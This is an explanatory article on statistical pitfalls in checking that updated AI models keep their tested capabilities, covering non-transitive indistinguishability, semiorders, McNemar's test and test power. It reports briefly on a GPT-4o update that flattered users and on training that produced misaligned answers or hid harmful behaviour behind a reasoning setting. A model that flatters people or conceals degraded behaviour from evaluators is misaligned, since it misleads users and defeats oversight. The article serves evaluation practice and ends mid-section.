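# Non-transitive indistinguishability in testing whether updated AI models keep their capabilities

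## What it means to say that an updated model matches a tested one

Non-transitive indistinguishability can occur when people compare things using an instrument of limited precision. The instrument shows no difference between A and B, or between B and C, but shows a clear difference between A and C. This matters in artificial intelligence because developers keep changing a model after testing it.

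A large language model produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Before releasing a model, the developer measures how well it does what customers want, such as programming or mathematics. For the most capable models, the developer also checks for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Later updates, sometimes only weeks apart, tend to be tested less thoroughly than the original release. The *reference model* is the fully tested model that later versions supposedly match. A *version chain* is a series of updates in which the developer compares each version with the one before it. *Drift* is the accumulated true difference between the current version and the reference model.

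### What counts as an update

A provider can change many parts of a model that people use through a chat window or a programming interface (API). Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort these changes by layer. At the model layer, the weights change through further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits). At the system layer, the weights stay the same, but the provider changes the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the filters against misuse, the tools and documents the model can use, the routing of requests, or the computation allowed per answer. A surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the API. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, add hardware and serving software to the list, and note that all of these can change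 while the model's public name stays the same.

Further training is the most obvious kind of update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training. Engineers often tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, and the resulting model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The model's results on standard evaluations had generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

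Training can also change behaviour far from what it targets. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, collects evidence of this. One research group trained a model to write insecure code and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and another found that training on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights, so some change in behaviour is expected. More efficient serving software should in theory leave the computation unchanged, but Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that it can also change the answers. Computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and these errors build up through the network. The same model may then answer differently depending on the hardware or the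 batch in which a request runs. Kübler and colleagues cite work on models that reason before answering, in which accuracy moved by up to 9% under changes that were lossless in theory.

Serving software can also break. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of complaints about its Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. One bug sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine load-balancing change. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, and the company conceded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

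Even an update that only edits a model's instructions can lower its performance in ways that testing misses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a line added to the system prompt of the company's programming assistant to limit the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. A month before adding the line, Anthropic had lowered the assistant's default amount of reasoning, which changed a setting but not the weights. It reversed that change too after users found the assistant less intelligent.

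Settings of this kind can even hide a change made elsewhere, so two models that match under one setting may differ under another. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Until the harmful share passed three quarters, the model's answers looked just like those of a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew.

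### Why developers do not repeat every test

Cost is part of the answer, especially for agents, systems in which a model works through a task over dozens of steps. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (standard set of test tasks) for software repair, costs several hundred dollars, and a pass over a longer, related benchmark cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. A team that re-evaluates after each change to the prompt or the model pays this dozens of times. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one public leaderboard cost $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs across 9 models and 9 benchmarks.

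Developers also run some tests only before certain launches. Under the review process OpenAI described in 2025, it checked "potentially frontier models" for severe risks such as bioweapons, and had internal and external testers attack frontier models and risky new products. An update that nobody regards as a new frontier model could be released without either kind of test.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes a reasonable case for selective testing, arguing that an update requires rechecking only the steps in an evaluation's reasoning whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Task definitions and scoring rules often remain valid, while claims about the model's outputs need new evidence once the model has changed materially. Laws and company policies may set separate requirements for reusing old tests. However, it is hard to know which steps an update has affected.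 If training on code can alter answers to questions about humanity, the developer's description of the update is a poor guide to what to retest.

### True success rate and measured score

A developer who says that two versions of a model match in programming ability is making a claim about a capability, but the evidence is a score on a finite list of problems. The *true success rate* is the share of all tasks of a given kind that the model would get right, which Kübler and colleagues define as the expected score over a probability distribution of tasks. The *measured score* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items tried.

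*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a benchmark's fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of those. Two models can therefore show a significant difference in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims that an updated model is as good at programming as the old one are nearly always about generalized accuracy.

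*Sampling error* is the difference between a model's score and its true success rate that arises by chance from the choice of sample. Its typical size is the *standard error*, which for a success rate p and n independently drawn items is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The score falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 58%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many problems.

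Models also add noise, since they can answer the same question differently when asked again. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from one unchanged model. Any difference between the samples is noise, and it shows how large an apparent change could be when the model hasn't changed.

### Testing for a difference

Suppose the reference model solves 82 of 164 problems (50%) and the updated version solves 76 (46%). A *hypothesis test* estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal (the null hypothesis). That frequency is the *p-value*. If each version were tested on its own random draw of 164 problems, the p-value would be about 0.5, meaning that two equally good versions would differ by six or more problems about half the time.

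By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Kübler and colleagues remark that this threshold has no deeper meaning. The six-problem gap is a *non-significant difference*, meaning it is too small, given the sample, to rule out chance. The threshold limits false alarms to about 5 in 100 when the versions are equal, but not how often the test misses a real change.

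A test's *power* is the probability that it reaches its positive verdict when that verdict is true. In a test for a difference, the positive verdict is "different". Suppose an update has cut a model's true success rate from 50% to 45%. With 164 problems for each version, the test would detect the loss about 15 times in 100. With 1,640 problems for each version, it would do so about 82 times in 100. A developer who ran the smaller test would most likely miss the loss.

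Comparisons can be more precise when both versions answer the same questions, as they usually do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing the answers question by question, which removes much of the variation due to the choice of questions. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring this pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 when the versions score around 50% and disagree on about one item in ten. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the uncertainty further. Any finite test will still usually miss small enough changes.

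### Not worse, not more capable, or equal within a margin

"The new version matches the old one" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one may be useless for another.

For wanted capabilities, the developer normally needs to show only that the new version is *not worse* than the reference, since improvements such as better code are acceptable. No finite sample can rule out a tiny loss, so before running the test the developer has to set a *margin*, the largest difference it will accept. A *non-inferiority test* then checks that any loss relative to the reference is smaller than the margin.

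For dangerous capabilities, the claim has to be that the new version is *not more capable* than the reference model. Suppose the reference model was too weak at finding software vulnerabilities to need strict safeguards. Further training meant to improve ordinary programming could also improve that skill, so a higher score would be a concern. Many tools for checking updates are not designed to detect such a gain. The test that Kübler and colleagues propose, for example, compares "no change" with only one alternative, that accuracy has fallen. This suits their purpose of catching damage from compression, but the test would not flag even a large gain.

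When people rely on the figure itself, a change in either direction matters, so the claim is that the versions are *equal within a margin*. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The one model still available under its 2025 name a year later continued to favour graduates of elite universities, but the premium it gave them had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The model passes if the standard is "no more biased on this point than before", but a regulator who still relies on the 2025 figure would overestimate the premium.

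Two models pass an *equivalence test* only if the data rule out differences as large as the margin in either direction. The standard version, known as TOST, uses two one-sided tests. Developers claim equivalence far more often than they test for it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Without a margin, "equivalent" has no definite meaning, so readers can't check the claim.

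### From one comparison to a chain

Suppose a developer fully tests version 0, the reference model. Version 1 shows no significant difference from version 0, so the developer treats the original test results as still valid. Later, version 2 shows no significant difference from version 1, and someone concludes that version 2 matches version 0 without comparing the two. This conclusion does not follow, because a finding of no significant difference is not transitive in the way that equality is (if a = b and b = c, then a = c). Version 2 may have lost a wanted ability, or gained a dangerous one, by an amount that a direct comparison with version 0 would have revealed. Comparing every new version with version 0 avoids this problem, but only while version 0 remains the reference. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that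 modify themselves, warns that changing the reference can bring back cumulative drift unless someone explicitly compares the new reference with its predecessor.

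## Why "cannot be told apart" does not carry over from pair to pair

"Shows no detectable difference from" is a relation between two models. Mathematicians classify relations by their properties:

- A relation is *reflexive* if everything has it to itself.
- It is *symmetric* if y has it to x whenever x has it to y.
- It is *transitive* if x has it to z whenever x has it to y and y has it to z.

"Has the same success rate as" has all three properties. "Has a higher success rate than" is only transitive.

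### A proof with three numbers

Suppose a comparison reveals a difference between two models only if their true success rates differ by more than some threshold t. Two models are then *indistinguishable* if their rates differ by no more than t. This relation is reflexive, because the gap between a model's rate and itself is zero, and symmetric, because the gap between two models' rates is the same in either order.

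Indistinguishability is not transitive. Suppose the threshold t is 3 percentage points, and versions 0, 1 and 2 have success rates of 50%, 48% and 46%. Versions 0 and 1 differ by 2 points, so they are indistinguishable, and so are versions 1 and 2. But versions 0 and 2 differ by 4 points, so they are distinguishable. This can happen with any threshold above zero, because two gaps of at most t can add up to as much as 2t. It can happen whether t comes from the limits of an instrument or from someone's choice, such as a developer's choice of margin.

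A relation with all three properties sorts a collection into classes whose members each match everything in their own class and nothing outside it. Luce (1956) points out in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* that economists rely on this when they assume that indifference between goods is transitive and group the goods into classes of equal preference. Indistinguishability does not sort models into such classes, because version 1 would have to share a class with both version 0 and version 2, and those two cannot share one.

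A tester could sort models into classes by cutting the scale into bands, such as 45–50% and 50–55%. Being in the same band is transitive, but the bands separate models at 49.9% and 50.1%, which no ordinary test could tell apart, and put models at 45.1% and 49.9% together.

### Weights, coffee and semiorders

In *Science and Hypothesis*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré found this pattern in early experiments on sensation. People could not tell a weight of 10 grams (A) from one of 11 grams (B), or B from one of 12 grams (C), but they could tell A from C. Poincaré wrote this as A = B, B = C, A < C, and called the three formulas contradictory. They are if "=" means that two sensations are identical, but not if it means that the difference between them is below a threshold. A better instrument lowers the threshold without removing the pattern. Poincaré observed that A and B may become distinct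 under a microscope, but some D between them will look the same as both.

Economists encountered the same problem when studying preferences. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The example uses 401 cups. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. The drinker can't detect the difference between any cup and the next and has no preference between them, but still prefers the first to the last. Luce took this to be evident and did not present it as an experiment. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also have no preference between the first cup and the last, even though they differ by four cubes of sugar.

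Luce called an ordering with this structure a *semiorder*. It describes which objects are clearly better than which others and leaves the remaining pairs undecided. In *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, Scott and Suppes (1958) simplified his conditions to three axioms, given below under Suzuki's names. We can check these on four versions with success rates of 50%, 48%, 46% and 42%, calling one version clearly better than another if it leads by more than 3 percentage points. The 50% version is then clearly better than the 46% and 42% versions, and the 48% and 46% versions are each clearly better than the 42% version.

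- *Irreflexivity*: nothing is clearly better than itself. This holds because the gap is zero.
- *Intervality*: if x is clearly better than y, and z is clearly better than w, then x is clearly better than w or z is clearly better than y. For instance, 50 is clearly better than 46, and 48 is clearly better than 42. The axiom holds here because 50 is clearly better than 42, and the same fact covers the only other case that needs checking (50 over 46 with 46 over 42). It holds for any scores and any threshold t, because (x − w) + (z − y) equals (x − y) + (z − w). That sum exceeds 2t, so at least one of the gaps x − w and z − y must exceed t.
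- *Semitransitivity*: if z is clearly better than x, and x is clearly better than y, then any other object w is clearly worse than z or clearly better than y. The only chain of this kind in the example is 50, 46, 42, and the remaining version, 48, is clearly better than 42. In general, z and y are more than 2t apart, so w can't be within t of both.

Scores with a fixed threshold therefore always produce a semiorder. Scott and Suppes proved the converse for finite collections. If a set of "clearly better" verdicts satisfies the semiorder axioms, each object can be given a number so that x is clearly better than y exactly when x's number is higher by more than a fixed amount. An ordinary scale read with limited precision can therefore produce a version chain in which every step passes but the end-to-end comparison fails, even without contradictory results or a faulty test.

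### Using a third object to separate a pair

Philosophers usually credit Bertrand Russell and Nelson Goodman with a way to restore transitivity, which is to count two things as the same if exactly the same things are indistinguishable from each. Scott and Suppes use this relation in their proof and call such objects perfect substitutes for each other. The relation is transitive because it compares the sets of things that each object is indistinguishable from. If x has the same set as y, and y has the same set as z, then x has the same set as z.

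The new standard can separate a pair that direct comparison cannot. With a 3-point threshold, versions scoring 50% and 48% look alike, but a version scoring 46% matches the one at 48% and not the one at 50%. Poincaré's 12-gram weight likewise separates 10 grams from 11. To separate 50% from 48%, a third version must score at least 45% but below 47%, or above 51% but no more than 53%. Each range is as wide as the gap between the pair, so separating closer pairs requires more closely spaced third objects.

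Whether two versions count as the same therefore depends on which other versions are available for comparison. Scott and Suppes note that removing objects from a semiorder can turn two distinct objects into perfect substitutes. Without the 46% version in the example above, nothing separates the 50% version from the 48% version. If there were a version at every point on the scale, only versions with exactly equal rates would count as the same. That would restore transitivity, but it is much stricter than what a developer means by "matches the reference model".

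A third model is also less useful in benchmark testing than a third weight is in comparing weights by hand. A person who reports only "heavier", "lighter" or "can't tell" discards any finer information, and comparisons with a third weight recover some of it. A benchmark already gives each version a numerical score, so scoring an extra model adds little or no information about the difference between the original two. A finding that the extra model matches one version but not the other may also be due to chance.

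### Does looking the same have to be non-transitive?

In *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (2001), Delia Graff Fara argued against Goodman and others that looking the same is transitive. She reasoned that if two patches of colour look the same, then the way they look is the same, and if one looks red, so does the other. Rejecting transitivity, she argued, would mean giving up these truisms. She also denied that experience or limited powers of discrimination show that looking the same is non-transitive.

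If she is right, Poincaré's example describes sensation poorly, but the proof about thresholds is unaffected. On a kitchen scale that rounds to the nearest gram, "gives the same reading as" is transitive, provided each object has one fixed reading. This relation resembles her claim about ways of looking. "Has a reading within one gram of" is not transitive, however the scale works. When a developer reports no significant difference between two versions, the scores are seldom identical, so the report is a claim of this second kind, and her argument doesn't apply to it.

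### When the threshold depends on the sample

Luce's semiorders use a fixed threshold, but psychologists usually define the just noticeable difference statistically, because people's judgements vary from trial to trial. Three years after introducing semiorders, Luce published a probabilistic theory of choice, and Horan's *Threshold Luce Rules* combines the two approaches. Tests on AI models also need a statistical account, because their threshold depends on the number of problems and their results vary by chance.

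The table shows how sample size affects whether a test can tell apart versions with true rates of 50%, 48% and 46%. The assumptions are that each version answers its own random sample of problems, that the test uses the usual 0.05 significance level, and that the observed gaps equal the true ones.

| Problems per version | Smallest significant gap | 50% against 48%, and 48% against 46% | 50% against 46% |
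|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 10.8 points | not significant | not significant |
| 1,640 | 3.4 points | not significant | significant |
| 16,400 | 1.1 points | significant | significant |

The models are the same in all three rows, but non-transitivity appears only in the middle one. With fewer problems, the test misses even the total loss from the first model to the last, and with more problems, it detects the loss at each step.

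The results also depend on chance. With 1,640 problems, a test would detect a true 2-point gap about 21 times in 100 and a true 4-point gap about 63 times in 100. If each of the three comparisons used fresh samples, the pattern in the middle row would appear in only about 39 of 100 repetitions. A second run may therefore reverse the result for a pair. A false alarm can even make a model appear to differ from itself, so indistinguishability as tested is not reflexive either.

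Unequal samples can also violate the semiorder axioms. Suppose three versions score 54%, 50% and 46% on 10,000 problems each, so each is significantly better than the next. A fourth version scores 50% on only 100 problems. Its score would have to differ from another version's by almost 10 points for the difference to be significant, so it cannot be told apart from any of the three. Semitransitivity rules this out, so no single threshold can describe these results. The version tested on the fewest problems is also the easiest to declare unchanged.

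### Language models that imitate one another

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) studies transitivity in a test that uses conversation instead of scores. It adapts Alan Turing's imitation game to arbitrary pairs of AI systems. A copy of model B acts as the judge and talks, with equal probability, either to another copy of B or to model A, which has instructions to imitate B. A passes if the judge identifies its partner correctly at most 50% of the time, plus a small allowance, ε. Passing isn't symmetric, because a capable model may imitate a weaker one that cannot imitate it.

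Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, explains that transitivity would be useful because it would sort AI systems into layers of equal intelligence, with each layer able to imitate those below. But even if A can imitate everything B does, and B can imitate C, A may not be able to imitate C, because the judge changes from B to C. C may ask different questions and recognise A where B failed to.

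Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the allowances add up if the imitator's outputs stay statistically close to the target's after every possible input. If A is within ε₁ of B, and B is within ε₂ of C, then A is within ε₁ + ε₂ of C. No one can check this very strong condition directly, since there are infinitely many possible inputs.

Their theorem for the game itself requires weaker but more complicated assumptions. Suppose A passes against B with allowance α, and B passes against C with allowance β. Then A passes against C with allowance

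ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

Here ζ is a lower bound on how often B, as judge, asks its partner to imitate C and then behaves as C would when judging. γ measures how far B's behaviour in that role departs from C's, and δ is the chance that A does worse when imitating C directly than when imitating B imitating C. Dividing by ζ has the largest effect on ε. If α, β, γ and δ are all 0.02 and ζ is 0.1, then ε is 0.26, so C might identify A correctly 76% of the time, even though the limit in each separate test was 52%.

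Keeping one judge for every comparison gives a much tighter result. If the judge uses the same questions for both targets at least 99% of the time, Mitropolsky and colleagues obtain an allowance of at most 0.01 + 1.011α + β, subject to some minor assumptions. That is close to α + β, as with a fixed threshold on a single scale.

They also ran the game on nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With an allowance of zero, the results were just under 60% transitive. Transitivity rose towards 100% as the allowance grew to one half, but at one half every model passes against every other. The zero-allowance figure probably overstates how often transitivity fails, because each estimate rested on only 50 to 80 games. If the judge were guessing, an estimate from that many games would have a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points, so chance would decide many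 close cases.

Conversation length had an effect similar to sample size. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude's success as judge rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. The experiment compared different developers' models rather than successive updates, and most games included questions about identity or style. It therefore provides evidence about how indistinguishability behaves, but not about whether updated models keep their capabilities.

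### Cyclic preferences are a different problem

In a semiorder, "clearly better" is always transitive, even when "cannot be told apart" is not. If x's score exceeds y's by more than the threshold t, and y's exceeds z's by more than t, then x's exceeds z's by more than 2t. A judge with *cyclic preferences* violates this transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of scores can reproduce such a cycle, with or without a threshold.

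Language models used as judges do show inconsistencies of this kind. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo choose between pairs of answers to the same instruction, then compared the choices across groups of three models that had written the answers. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on about 4% of instructions when the three models differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates were between 21% and 23% regardless of the differences in quality. Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, was part of the cause, but some violations remained on instructions where changing the order of the answers did not change GPT-4-Turbo's preferences.

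These violations largely averaged out over the whole set of instructions, where Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won half the time against GPT-4o's, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. If the judgments were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo's answers would also have won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's, but they won 72%. Such discrepancies made rankings depend on the baseline, the model against which the judge compared all the others. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank under every baseline.

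Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting a single set of scores to the results. This advice is about ranking, so a developer can still compare each update directly with the reference model to check whether it still matches. However, when a language model is the judge, the version with the higher win rate against the reference may not win a direct comparison with another version, especially when the two are close in quality.

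## What a non-significant difference between two versions shows

A developer checking an update usually runs both versions on the same benchmark and compares the total scores. Suppose the reference model solves 500 of 1,000 problems and the updated version solves 480. The totals show a loss of 2 percentage points, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many problems the two versions' results differ on, and the totals don't show whether that is 20 or several hundred.

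### Lost items, gained items and McNemar's test

Comparing the versions item by item produces a two-by-two table. The 1,000 problems might divide like this:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Update right** | 440 | 40 |
| **Update wrong** | 60 | 460 |

A *flip* is an item that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The table contains 60 lost items, which only the reference model solved, and 40 gained items, which only the update solved. The *flip rate*, the share of items that flip, is 10%. The other 900 items add the same amount to both scores, so the difference of 2 percentage points, (60 − 40)/1,000, comes from the flips.

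In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar based a significance test on this fact. If two versions have the same true success rate, an item is as likely to be lost as gained, so each flip is like a fair coin toss. With L lost and G gained items, the expected number of losses is (L + G)/2, with a standard deviation of √(L + G)/2. L exceeds the expected number by (L − G)/2, or (L − G)/√(L + G) standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of this number of standard deviations, (L − G)²/(L + G). When the versions are equally good, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable.

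Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use an exact, one-sided form of the test. They calculate the probability that a fair coin would give at least as many heads as the comparison had losses. The probability of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses is 0.028, so the 2-point loss is significant. To check whether a dangerous capability has grown, a developer would have to count gained items instead.

### The cost of ignoring the pairing

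A developer who has only the two totals might treat them as coming from separate sets of items. If both versions have a true success rate p, that assumption gives the difference between their scores a variance of 2p(1 − p)/N for N items. On shared items, the variance is the flip rate divided by N. With success rates near 50% and a flip rate of 10%, these variances come to 0.5/N and 0.1/N. Treating the items as separate therefore makes the standard error √5, or about 2.2, times too large, which is how the figure from Kübler and colleagues arises.

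In the example, the standard error rises from 1 point to 2.2 points and the one-sided p-value from 0.03 to 0.19. The loss is no longer significant, even though neither model's answers have changed. Discarding four of every five problems would have reduced precision by about the same amount.

Pairing usually helps less when the models are not closely related. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired variance is typically about half the unpaired variance. On HumanEval's 164 problems, pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8. Combining pairing with averaging over several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

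### The same loss on a smaller benchmark

Suppose the developer uses only 200 problems and finds 12 lost and 8 gained. As before, the loss is 2 points, the flip rate is 10%, and 60% of the flips are losses. But a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25.

The smaller test's 95% *confidence interval*, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 6. The larger test's interval runs from almost no loss to a loss of 4 points. The smaller test therefore did not show the models to be more alike, and the update that "passed" it could be worse than the one that failed the larger test.

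Running the 200 problems ten times would still test only 200 problems. Kübler and colleagues point out that if every run produced the same flips, counting them all would shrink the p-value without adding information. In this example, ten identical runs would total 120 losses and 80 gains, giving a p-value of about 0.003. Kübler and colleagues instead average each version's results on each problem, then randomly swap the two versions' averages within problems to see what differences chance would produce.

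Their formula for the test's power is approximately

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/f))

where δ is the true loss, N is the number of items, f is the flip rate, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The number 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. For a true loss of 2 points and a flip rate of 10%, the power is 64% with 1,000 items and 23% with 200.

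Flips that cancel out add noise, so a higher flip rate means more items are needed to detect the same loss. Detecting a loss of 0.2 points 95% of the time takes about 81,000 items if 3% of them flip, and about 271,000 if 10% do. A developer therefore cannot choose a sample size from the score alone. *The Cost of Language* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, likewise warns that power calculations for independent groups do not apply to paired results.

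Questions whose results never flip between right and wrong contribute nothing to the test. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with some randomness in its answers, and found that nearly half the questions had the same result every time. The remaining questions included 86% of the flips caused by one form of compression and 89% of those caused by another. The shortcut of removing stable questions is riskier for updates that involve further training, because training could break skills that random variation never affects.

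### What the Amazon study found

Kübler and colleagues tried their test on modified versions of four open models, using up to six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. The benchmarks ranged from 541 items to 12,032, and the researchers propose three ways of combining them:

- The *pooled test* adds up all the lost and gained items as if they came from one benchmark. It works best when an update harms every benchmark about equally.
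- The *max drop test* takes the benchmark with the largest value of (L − G)/√(L + G), and simulates how large the worst result would be if nothing had changed. It is best at finding damage confined to one benchmark.
- *Fisher's method* calculates a p-value for each benchmark and adds up their logarithms. Its power is usually between those of the other two.

A version is flagged if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. In theory, this rule could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate was lower in simulations.

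Researchers tested Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, with its key-value cache (the intermediate results a model reuses while writing) stored in 8-bit numbers and its attention calculations run at the same precision. This version failed 1,241 items that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 1,042 that the original had failed, a net drop of 0.79 points. The pooled p-value was 1.69 × 10⁻⁵, so equally good versions would produce a drop at least this large about 17 times in a million. Under a rule of thumb from earlier work, which treats drops of up to 2 points as negligible, this drop would have been ignored.

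Some of the individual benchmarks would have passed it too. The model lost 25 items and gained 25 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It lost and gained 23 on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and lost 16 and gained 20 on MuSR, which tests reasoning. These results are weak evidence that the change did not harm those skills. By the power formula, a true loss of 0.79 points on each benchmark would have had about a 38% chance of being detected on GPQA, 16% on IFEval and 26% on MuSR.

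The study's claim to detect drops of 0.3 points is based on the same change to Llama-3.3 70B Instruct, which lost 453 of 20,282 items and gained 395. The drop was 0.29 points, and the p-values were 0.025 (pooled), 0.046 (max drop) and 0.076 (Fisher). This evidence is much weaker, since correcting for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, and the researchers also examined more than a dozen versions. By the power formula, a pooled test of this size would detect a true loss of 0.3 points about two-thirds of the time.

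The methods can also disagree. For a version of the 8B model with its weights stored in 8 bits, the pooled method gave a p-value of 0.21, but the other two methods gave about 0.013. This was largely because the version got 17 GPQA items wrong that the original got right, and only 4 right that the original got wrong. The rule therefore flags this version even though its overall score fell by only 0.11 points.

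### Flips without any loss

Even changes that should have no effect produced flips. When Kübler and colleagues ran the unmodified 8B model a second time with the same command, 331 items (1.3%) flipped, all but three of them in the MATH benchmark. Switching the serving software, the number of processors or the type of processor flipped between 2.4% and 2.8% of items.

These runs did not use random sampling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that rounding errors can change an answer even when a model always picks the most probable next word, because they can change which of two almost equally probable words ranks higher.

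In the second run of the 8B model, the flips nearly balanced (163 losses and 168 gains, p = 0.63). None of the other supposedly lossless changes produced a significant loss either. Larger numbers of flips can also balance. Another 8-bit version of the 8B model flipped 8.7% of items, almost as many as the version with the compressed cache, but had 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains. Such flips may still matter as a sign of changed behaviour, but they are not evidence of a lower success rate.

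### Absence of evidence

Medical researchers have often mistaken a non-significant result for proof that two treatments work equally well. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A sample size calculation had shown that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had 100. This gave it a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference, no better than the chance that such a test would report a difference between identical treatments. The trial's report nevertheless called the treatments equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

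Altman and Bland also discuss 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, but the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The non-significant results long delayed recognition of the drugs' value.

A developer can make the same mistake by testing benchmarks separately. Five benchmarks of 200 items could each show 12 losses and 8 gains, with a p-value of 0.25. Each benchmark would pass on its own, but the combined results are the 60 losses and 40 gains that gave a p-value of 0.03.

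*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) contains extreme examples from comparisons of language model prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 20 flawed problems in one set with the first prompt and 19 with the second. The p-value was 1, the highest possible, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 12. Even where no item flipped, the interval for 20 problems extended 16 points in each direction. The test cannot detect a loss with so few flips, because even four losses and no gains give a one-sided p-value of 0.06. A significant result requires at least five flips.

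Some researchers report non-significant results correctly. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) compares a method of shortening prompts with the strongest of seven alternatives. Of 56 comparisons, 47 were inconclusive and nine were significant losses, and the paper notes that these counts do not establish equal performance. Confidence intervals make it easier to see why a non-significant result does not establish equality. The letter *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) criticised a study that had dismissed adenoid removal as ineffective against ear infections, although the study's interval was compatible with an 18-point reduction in risk.

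### Why weak tests are easy to pass

If an update passes whenever its loss is not significant, a less informative test is easier to pass. The table gives the approximate chance of passing at a flip rate of 10%.

| Items | No true loss | 1-point loss | 2-point loss | 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 88% | 77% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 74% | 36% | under 1% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 28% | under 1% | under 1% |

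A smaller test makes a damaged update much more likely to pass, while an undamaged one passes 95% of the time in every row. More noise has a similar effect. With 1,000 items and a 2-point loss, raising the flip rate from 5% to 20% increases the chance of passing from 12% to 59%.

A developer may end up with insensitive tests without intending to, because small benchmarks are cheaper than large ones and a single noisy run costs less than an average of several. A rule that accepts an update whenever its difference from the previous version is non-significant gives the developer no reason to pay for more sensitive tests, and a developer who does pay for them will have more updates rejected.

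### Using the test as an alarm

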